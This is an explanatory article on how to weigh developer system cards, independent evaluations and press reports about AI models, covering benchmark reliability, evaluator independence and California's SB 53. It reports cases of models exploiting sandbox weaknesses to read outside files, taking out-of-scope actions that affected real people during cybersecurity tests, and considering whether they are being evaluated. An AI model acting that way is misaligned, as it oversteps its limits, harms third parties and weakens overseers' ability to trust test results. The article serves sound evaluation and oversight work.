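# Weighing developer documents, independent evaluations and press reports in assessments of AI models

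## The kinds of source behind a claim about an AI model

Claims about how capable or safe an artificial intelligence (AI) model is can come from three kinds of source: the model's developer, outside evaluators and journalists. The developer is the company that builds a model and offers it to others, as Anthropic does with its Claude models and OpenAI with its GPT models. Governments, business customers and researchers rely on claims about these models, but few of them can check the claims themselves. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Developers also hold other evidence, such as records of training or of use inside the company, that outsiders can see only if the developer releases it.

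### Capability, safety and the tests for them

A capability assessment tries to find out what a model can do, such as write working software or plan an experiment. A safety assessment considers what harm the model could cause, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody wanted, and whether the developer's precautions are enough. The two overlap, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who use them to break in. But a capability finding does not establish how the model will behave. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, considered in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 how far the model might speed up AI research and development (METR, 2026). It said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims and behaviour match what its developer intended, or to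 verify that Anthropic had kept to the thresholds in its own policies. Citing the summary as evidence that Opus 5.5 is safe would therefore misrepresent what METR assessed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark consists of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Scores like these depend partly on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to bring out what a model can do. With poor elicitation a strong model gets a low score, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model or the testing was weak.

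Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and gives its test results, known risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers both sorts of assessment, from coding benchmarks to tests of whether the model stays honest under pressure. Anthropic ran most of those evaluations itself.

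### Three kinds of source

A *developer document* is anything a developer publishes about its own model or practices. System cards are the longest kind, but launch posts, risk reports and safety policies also count.

A *third-party evaluation* is a test or audit by a body other than the developer, even one with ties to the developer. An *independent evaluation* is a third-party evaluation whose methods, conclusions and publication the developer does not control. Developers can have partial control, so independence is a matter of degree.

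A *press report* is a news item by a journalist, who may have done original reporting or may be repeating what others published.

Specialists' reviews of new system cards fit none of these categories well, since they are often written without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. Such a review can be valuable evidence about the document, but it adds little evidence about the model beyond what the developer had already published.

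### Who produced it, who chose it, who passes it on

A document's publisher is a poor guide to the kind of evidence in it. A system card can contain an outsider's finding, and a news story can consist entirely of a developer's figures. It works better to ask of each piece of evidence who produced it, who chose what to publish, and who is passing it on.

The producer of a result chose the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring, so measurement errors start with those choices. Whoever decided what to publish could have left out the bad runs. Someone who passes the result on can shorten or misunderstand the original, and often can confirm little more than that it exists.

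An outside finding summarised in a developer's system card may rest partly on the developer's own evidence. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's external testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR (2026) listed its primary evidence as some background on earlier models and a body of information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a small number of its own tests, over ten business days. It then drafted the summary, which Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit, and signed off on the final text. METR's finding is therefore only partly a second opinion, because it relies in part on evidence Anthropic supplied.

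A developer's summary of an outside evaluation can also be out of date. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. When an outside evaluator has published its own report, that report is a better source than the developer's summary.

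When a developer pays a security company to test its model, the company still produces the evidence, just as an unpaid evaluator would. The effect of the payment depends on the contract and on how much the tester hopes for another one. Payment does not settle who controls the text. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay and Anthropic could still propose edits, while a paid tester could in principle be free to publish what it likes. Readers often cannot find out what the arrangement was. Pogorelec relays a statement by Anthropic that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tried. The firm produced that evidence, Anthropic chose to publish it and a journalist passed it on. Because the firm is unnamed, outsiders cannot ask it how it ran the test or whether Anthropic paid for it.

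When a journalist obtains and publishes a developer's leaked internal test results, the evidence is still the developer's, with whatever faults its tests had. But the leaker and the journalist, rather than the developer, chose what to make public, and the leaker may have handed over only the worst pages. The journalist contributes by establishing that the document is genuine and asking the company about it.

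The origin of some stories is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, out of its pre-release testing. No benchmark would reveal that. But "reportedly" suggests that the outlet was relaying someone's account, so the story is about as reliable as that account.

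The raw record behind a claim and the interpretation of that record sometimes come from different organisations. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic, the model's developer, interpreted the record from AISI's runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside an independent report. The roles were reversed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written an argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low and had shared drafts and other material with METR, which judged whether the argument held up.

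### Independence, reliability and credibility

Independence, reliability and credibility are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Independence* describes a source's relation to a party with something at stake, here usually the developer. *Reliability* is how often the source has been right over many claims. *Credibility* belongs to a single claim, and depends on how specific the claim is, whether anyone can check it and how well it fits the other evidence. Formal grading scales in intelligence work have separate grades for the source and the claim for this reason.

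A developer is never independent of its own model, but its mistakes need not come from self-interest. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low". The error made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was. Anthropic also admitted that the card had described a grading change not yet made in the runs behind one set of published scores. Both errors are reasons to trust the card less, though the public list of corrections partly offsets them.

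Claims from one source can also differ a good deal in credibility. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos 5.1 card that during a test by an outside partner, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) and read files outside it. A company gains little by inventing such an incident, so the disclosure is easy to believe. In the same sentence, Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". That rating deserves more caution because it serves the company's interest.

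At the other extreme, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is a forum post written under a pseudonym with hardly any track record. But its central figures come from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which it links to, so anyone can check them, and it barely matters for those figures who cheema is.

### Claude Mythos 5.2, November to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and rated the risk from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating but objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. The card included a summary by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

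The next day Pogorelec reported on the release for Help Net Security, a trade publication. The article included Anthropic's results from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

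AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2. A day later, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an item on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed one of AISI's findings, that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

| Item | Who produced the evidence | Who chose to publish it | Who passed it on |
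|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" misalignment risk | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mowshowitz |
| 3.1% in the sandbox test | Anthropic | Anthropic | Pogorelec |
| A step above Fable 5.1 | METR, partly from Anthropic's information | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic, in the system card |
| 96% of runs | AISI | AISI | 凤凰网 |

A reader with only Anthropic's documents would have had by far the most detail, but little outside evidence to check it against. That reader might also have misjudged the rating "low", which is not the lowest on Anthropic's scale. The company had rated alignment risk "very low" for Mythos 5, and raised the rating to "low" with Mythos 5.1 in September because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

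Help Net Security reported "less sandbox-breaking behavior" in its headline. The improvement is enormous compared with Mythos 5, but only a fifth of a percentage point compared with Opus 5.5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, covered the release for another trade outlet on the same day and also attributed the claim to Anthropic. The second article adds little confirmation because both reports rely on the same set of tests.

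AISI's 96% figure comes from one test and measures how often the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being evaluated or acting differently as a result. A reader who saw only this figure might still mistake it for proof that the model nearly always has testing in mind and behaves well only when watched. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model leaves a sandbox or how large the overall risk is.

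AISI's finding does affect how far Anthropic's figures can be generalised. If a model often thinks it may be in a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The 3.1% may be accurate for the scenarios Anthropic ran and still be a poor forecast for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, is more common than the company believed.

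Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has its own figure on evaluation awareness, which is much lower than AISI's 96%. As cheema reports, 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model scored six or more out of ten for it, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The two figures measure different things, so the gap needn't mean that Anthropic is playing the problem down. AISI's figure is for runs in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation, whereas a transcript in Anthropic's audit scored six or more only if readings from inside the model connected the awareness to a concrete choice. A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does, so one would expect Anthropic's figure to be lower even if the scenarios were the same. Neither figure estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction, which is what cheema was asking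 Anthropic for.

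## What developers' own documents can establish

The credibility of a developer's statement about its own model depends mostly on whether anyone else could find out if it were wrong, and on what the developer gains if people believe it.

### What a developer's word is worth

Only the developer knows some facts about a model, such as how much computing power it spent on training, what the training data contained and how its staff use the model before release, so its word is usually the only evidence for them. Lies are probably rare, since many employees know the truth and any of them might talk, but omissions are common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Of these, 29 gave the amount of training text, 12 gave the computing power, and only two described the mixture of training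 data fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The figure of two is less reliable than the others because Türkoğlu used language models to classify what the reports disclosed, and the models often disagreed about the data mixture.

A score on a public benchmark is easier to trust, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test and expose an inflated score. But this deters exaggeration only if somebody does rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Developers also share little of the information that outsiders need to repeat a test. In 180 pairs where both the developer and a third party had reported results, third parties had supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed, such as the maximum length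 of an answer. Developers had supplied none, though a blank in the database may sometimes mean that nobody transcribed the setting. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the same database, advises officials to treat a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

Developers' statements that a danger is absent call for more suspicion than their claims of high capability, because the incentive to test thoroughly is reversed. A company that wants a high coding score has good reason to get the model's best performance, but if it wants to show that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, a weak test will give the answer it hopes for. A small study or a clumsy prompt is enough to produce that answer, even if nobody cheats.

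A developer's choice of statistical method can affect its findings as much as the test itself. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 critique by Chan, examines OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helps people create biological weapons. OpenAI divided the task into five stages, from thinking up a threat to releasing it, and measured how much the model helped experts and students. Experts did better with GPT-4 at all five stages, and students at three. But OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and corrected for multiple testing, which in effect lowers the usual 5% threshold for significance to 1%, and it reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objected that the stages were parts of a single task, so OpenAI should have added them together, and that the combined effect for experts was significant. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, and there is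 no need to suspect bad faith, but someone who read only "no significant effect" would not know that the experts improved at every stage.

A promise establishes what a company had committed to when it published the promise, but outsiders often can't tell whether the company then kept it. METR, for example, did not try to verify that Anthropic had kept to its own thresholds. Companies also revise their promises. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lets a large developer change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Citations of a safety framework should therefore give its version or date.

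A developer's statements are easiest to believe when they go against its own interest, as when Anthropic disclosed that a model had exploited a weakness in its sandbox. But an admission that a model is alarmingly good at hacking can also advertise the model. And if an outsider already has the evidence, as AISI did after the incident in its cybersecurity tests, the company loses little by confirming what happened.

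### How a true score can mislead

Chan thought that headline claims often mislead but that "specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct". Correct scores can still mislead because of the choices a company makes in producing and reporting them, including which benchmarks to publish. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the set that CAISI (2026) had fixed in advance.

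CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 on one benchmark, a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, and did not accuse the company of reporting false numbers. V4 scored 90% on that benchmark and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A reader who saw only the first comparison would underestimate the gap between the models, even though the figures were accurate.

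A model's score also depends on how the tester chooses to run the test. In tests of longer tasks, the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts usually matter less for recent models on simple question sets, but they can still affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, had supplied.

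A company can also test its own model with a better prompt than was used for rival models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it published a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step. According to Chan, the scores OpenAI published for the other models came from tests without that prompt. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned the prompt in its caption but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

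The number of attempts can make a much larger difference. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10% and the model gets eight tries, that chance is 57%. So a company could truthfully report 10% or 57% for the same model, depending on whether it averaged the tries or counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. Letting the model use more computing power on each answer can also raise its score.

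Computing power was part of a dispute in 2025 over OpenAI's o3 model. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it could get over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in "aggressive test-time compute settings". *Nobody’s Perfect*, an article on the trade site Techstrong, reported that Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, later tested o3 and measured 10%. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had reached its figure with a different version of o3. Chen had stated the condition, but anyone who remembered only the 25% would have expected far too much of the model on sale.

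A score also looks better or worse depending on which scores a company compares it with. Of Türkoğlu's 40 reports, 22 took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the rival models under one set-up. Copied scores can be out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its table used GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half the benchmarks where both had results, though after using the models, Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly better.

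Even current scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ between sources. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report that lists the source of every score it borrows, notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on the Multi-challenge benchmark in a report by NVIDIA, but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. A competitor could correctly cite the lower score and make its own model look about 13 points better by comparison.

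A high benchmark score may reflect memorization more than ability if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, and the developer may not know that they were. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which can't easily leak into training data. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would heavy practice on the style of public benchmarks, and CAISI's result doesn't separate the two. Models with internet access can also look up answers during the test. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI found models doing this, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

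The tested model may also differ from the one people get. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released for download ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and LMArena tightened its own rules.

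Evaluators can have good reasons to test a different version of a model from the one customers use. CAISI ran its capability tests of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The results are a fair measure of the models' abilities, but they don't accurately describe what an ordinary customer would get.

### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

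Epoch AI has checked how far developers' scores on GPQA Diamond differ from its own. The benchmark consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by experts. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best performer among the models it had tested and compared the developer's score with the result of its own standardised runs. It runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which averages out some of the luck.

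| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Only seven of these scores are strictly self-reported. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Among the seven, the developer's score was higher in six cases, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Epoch found that none of the individual differences was statistically significant and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

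This is good evidence that developers did not grossly exaggerate their scores, at least on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that they did not inflate them slightly. The standard errors of Epoch's scores ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score could have been roughly four to six points above Epoch's, depending on the model, without failing the test. Because the comparison included only one model per developer, it also left out a known exception. For the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch measured 55%, give or take three points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers so often leave out their prompts and temperature (the setting for how random a model's answers are).

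The comparison also can't detect training on the test questions, which would raise Epoch's score along with the developer's. It can't detect selective reporting either, since Epoch looked at a single benchmark. For example, Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick held up, but Meta's promotion of the model on LMArena misled people.

Epoch's result has even less bearing on safety claims, because a company could report its GPQA scores scrupulously and still be far too optimistic about danger. GPQA Diamond has an answer key, and anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply, so a developer that inflates its score is likely to get caught. There is no answer key for checking a claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's work. The developer usually designs the tests behind such a claim, often relies on internal records that outsiders can't see, and hopes for a low score rather than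 the high one it wants on GPQA.

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a newer and broader comparison, found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores, each for the same model and benchmark, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 6.6 points. The bias was much the same for American and Chinese developers.

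That figure is a rough estimate. Donahue worked alone and used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks across three databases. Developers seldom publish their test set-ups, which makes them hard to match, so part of the five points may come from differences in set-up. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists other limitations and mentions an audit that found 27 methodological issues. It also presents one pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

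Reuel and colleagues also found that in 94 of 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. That count doesn't account for chance variation or show whose score was higher, but together with Donahue's figure it suggests that the close agreement on GPQA Diamond is unusual. A developer's score is probably right to within several points, which is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but gives little support to a claim that one model beats another by a point or two.

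### The case for giving developers more weight

When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree, the evaluator may be wrong. Epoch AI describes how evaluators who use an open model through a hosting company can receive empty or truncated answers, which a careless tester would mark as failures. Such bugs affect new models most, just when evaluators are in a hurry to publish. The developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on one benchmark through MiniMax's own programming interface than through the standard one. A tester who used the standard interface would have badly underrated the model through no fault of MiniMax.

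CAISI seems to accept this point. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommended, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The developer's figure may well be the better estimate of how capable a model is at its best, because nobody else has had as long to learn how to get good results from it.

Developers also have by far the deepest access to their models. They can test unfinished versions, read the training data and watch the model's behavior over months of internal use, whereas METR's review of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days. This access is a strong reason to take what a developer reports seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust its overall verdict, because the developer can leave out problems it has found. Z.ai, for instance, published no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found in its own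 tests that the model never refused to help develop software exploits.

### Legal duties and penalties

Laws can make developers' statements better evidence, either by requiring them to publish something or by punishing false statements. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the data they trained them on. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives 64 of these summaries two scores, each out of 100, for transparency (how the company provides the information) and usefulness (whether the information is enough for the people who need it). The median is 65.5 for transparency and 51 for usefulness.

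The scores vary widely. The summary for the models Baguettotron and Monad scored 97 on both measures, while the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 32 and 24. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 47 overall, but only 7 for the usefulness of its section on public data sources. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 58 and 49.

These scores are the lab's own judgements, and the sample contains near-duplicates, including six Claude entries with identical overall scores. The lab also left out models with no summary, so the medians cover only companies that had published one. Even so, the assessment is fair evidence that a document required by law may not be very informative. High scores for some small developers suggest that a full summary is feasible, although it is presumably easier to write for a company with less data or less to lose from copyright lawsuits.

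California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer, meaning one that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. They face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

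The ban is narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The ban usually wouldn't cover an inflated coding score or a false account of the training data.

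The ban also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere claim of low risk based on a weak test might well qualify. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

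SB 53 strengthens developers' promises and their statements that a danger is absent, both of which are otherwise hard to trust. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework is liable for the same penalty as one that lies about it, so the framework is more than a statement of intent. The law also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, which makes it riskier for a developer to lie about facts that nobody outside the company can check. But companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

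In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI can contest this allegation in court. The suit needn't depend on SB 53, because California also has general laws against deceiving the public. Still, developers deciding how to describe their risks now have to consider that a prosecutor is willing to sue.

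That could also make developers say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, but it can't make executives speak freely in interviews or add details that the law doesn't ask for. A cautious lawyer would probably cut the voluntary admissions first, and those are among the most believable things a developer publishes.

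## What makes an evaluator independent

An outside test is most useful as a check on a developer when the developer had no way to influence the result. There are many kinds of influence, and an evaluator can avoid some but not others. For example, METR took no payment for its work on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could still propose edits to its summary. Calling an evaluator "independent" hides these differences, so it helps to break independence into parts that a reader can check separately.

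### Seven parts of independence

*Ownership and control* means the power to appoint an evaluator's leaders, dismiss them or give them orders. This is usually the easiest part of independence to check, because boards and owners tend to be public. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation organisations, sets a minimum condition that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them.

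*Financial interest* covers shares in the developer, fees, gifts and any other business between the two. A fee that depends on the findings is the worst case, and the letter rules it out. Evaluators have different policies on gifts. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts them and publishes their share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations without conditions from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%.

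*Staff ties* include past jobs, job offers, shares and friendships, and outsiders mostly see only the ones evaluators disclose. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under accounting rules METR would probably have to recuse itself, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. That standard may be too strict for a field where so few people can test the most advanced models, but the shortage of experts doesn't make the ties harmless.

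The choice of method matters because the same data can support quite different answers. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate, based on an index of model capabilities, was 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, but that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Whoever chooses the analysis can therefore strongly influence the result. Safety questions leave even more to judgement. As Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a personal essay by a METR employee, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

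*Control of conclusions* is the power to change what the evaluator says it found. A published disagreement is good evidence that the developer lacks this power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

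*Freedom to publish* is separate from freedom to reach a conclusion, because a developer can leave an evaluator's conclusion unchanged but still delay its publication or remove the evidence for it. Without that evidence, the conclusion is much harder for others to check.

The last part of independence is the *ability to continue without the developer's consent*. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test V4 Pro, since anyone can download the model. The developer of a closed model, however, can stop granting access. Anthropic reportedly did something close to this when it left AISI, a government body with a good record, out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, and AISI had no obvious way to insist on taking part.

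Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's own definition, which is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees. Operational independence is the difficult part of the test, because an evaluator who works on a company's systems, with a company login, depends on the company every day.

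### AEF-1, condition by condition

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, turns several of these parts into conditions evaluators can report against. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, with a checklist for evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page describes Transluce as the Forum's founder and chair, and METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards METR staff contributed to. Both organisations therefore report against a standard they helped to create. This is common in young professions, but it means nobody outside the field decided how strict the standard should be.

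The standard applies to a single evaluation, so the same organisation could meet it for one evaluation and fail it for another. Its central condition on control, in section 2.2, requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Influence that falls short of control doesn't violate this condition.

Under section 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet this requirement. Its staff must report potential conflicts. At a minimum, Transluce bars anyone from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

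Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. These include equity stakes that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Because disclosing a conflict satisfies this section, an evaluation can meet it with a conflict that many readers would find disqualifying.

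AEF-1 also has conditions on what the evaluator needs to do the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them as follows:

- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results

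Evaluators must also be open about their methods. A standard on independence should cover methods and access because a developer can control a result by restricting the test. If an evaluator gets only two days and a few hundred queries, it may miss serious problems even if it is free to publish whatever it finds.

The biggest gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't address whether an evaluator can continue evaluating a developer's models. Adan and colleagues observe that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess the evaluation. If a developer grants generous access, reads a critical report and never invites that evaluator back, the completed evaluation still meets AEF-1, and the standard can't be applied to later evaluations that never take place.

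The Forum doesn't treat AEF-1 as final. In its September letter, which covers evaluators who work inside companies, it calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unfavourable report, and it acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary". Some evaluators have added their own rules. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, follows AEF-1 and also does not let developers redact its results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings.

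### Bak-Coleman's objections

In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 28, 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that evaluators' independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would think them free of undue influence, not on their own claims to it. METR's conflict policy applies much the same test by requiring staff to consider whether an unaffiliated person who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's twelve members fail his test as a group, because people and money circulate between AI companies, charities and evaluators.

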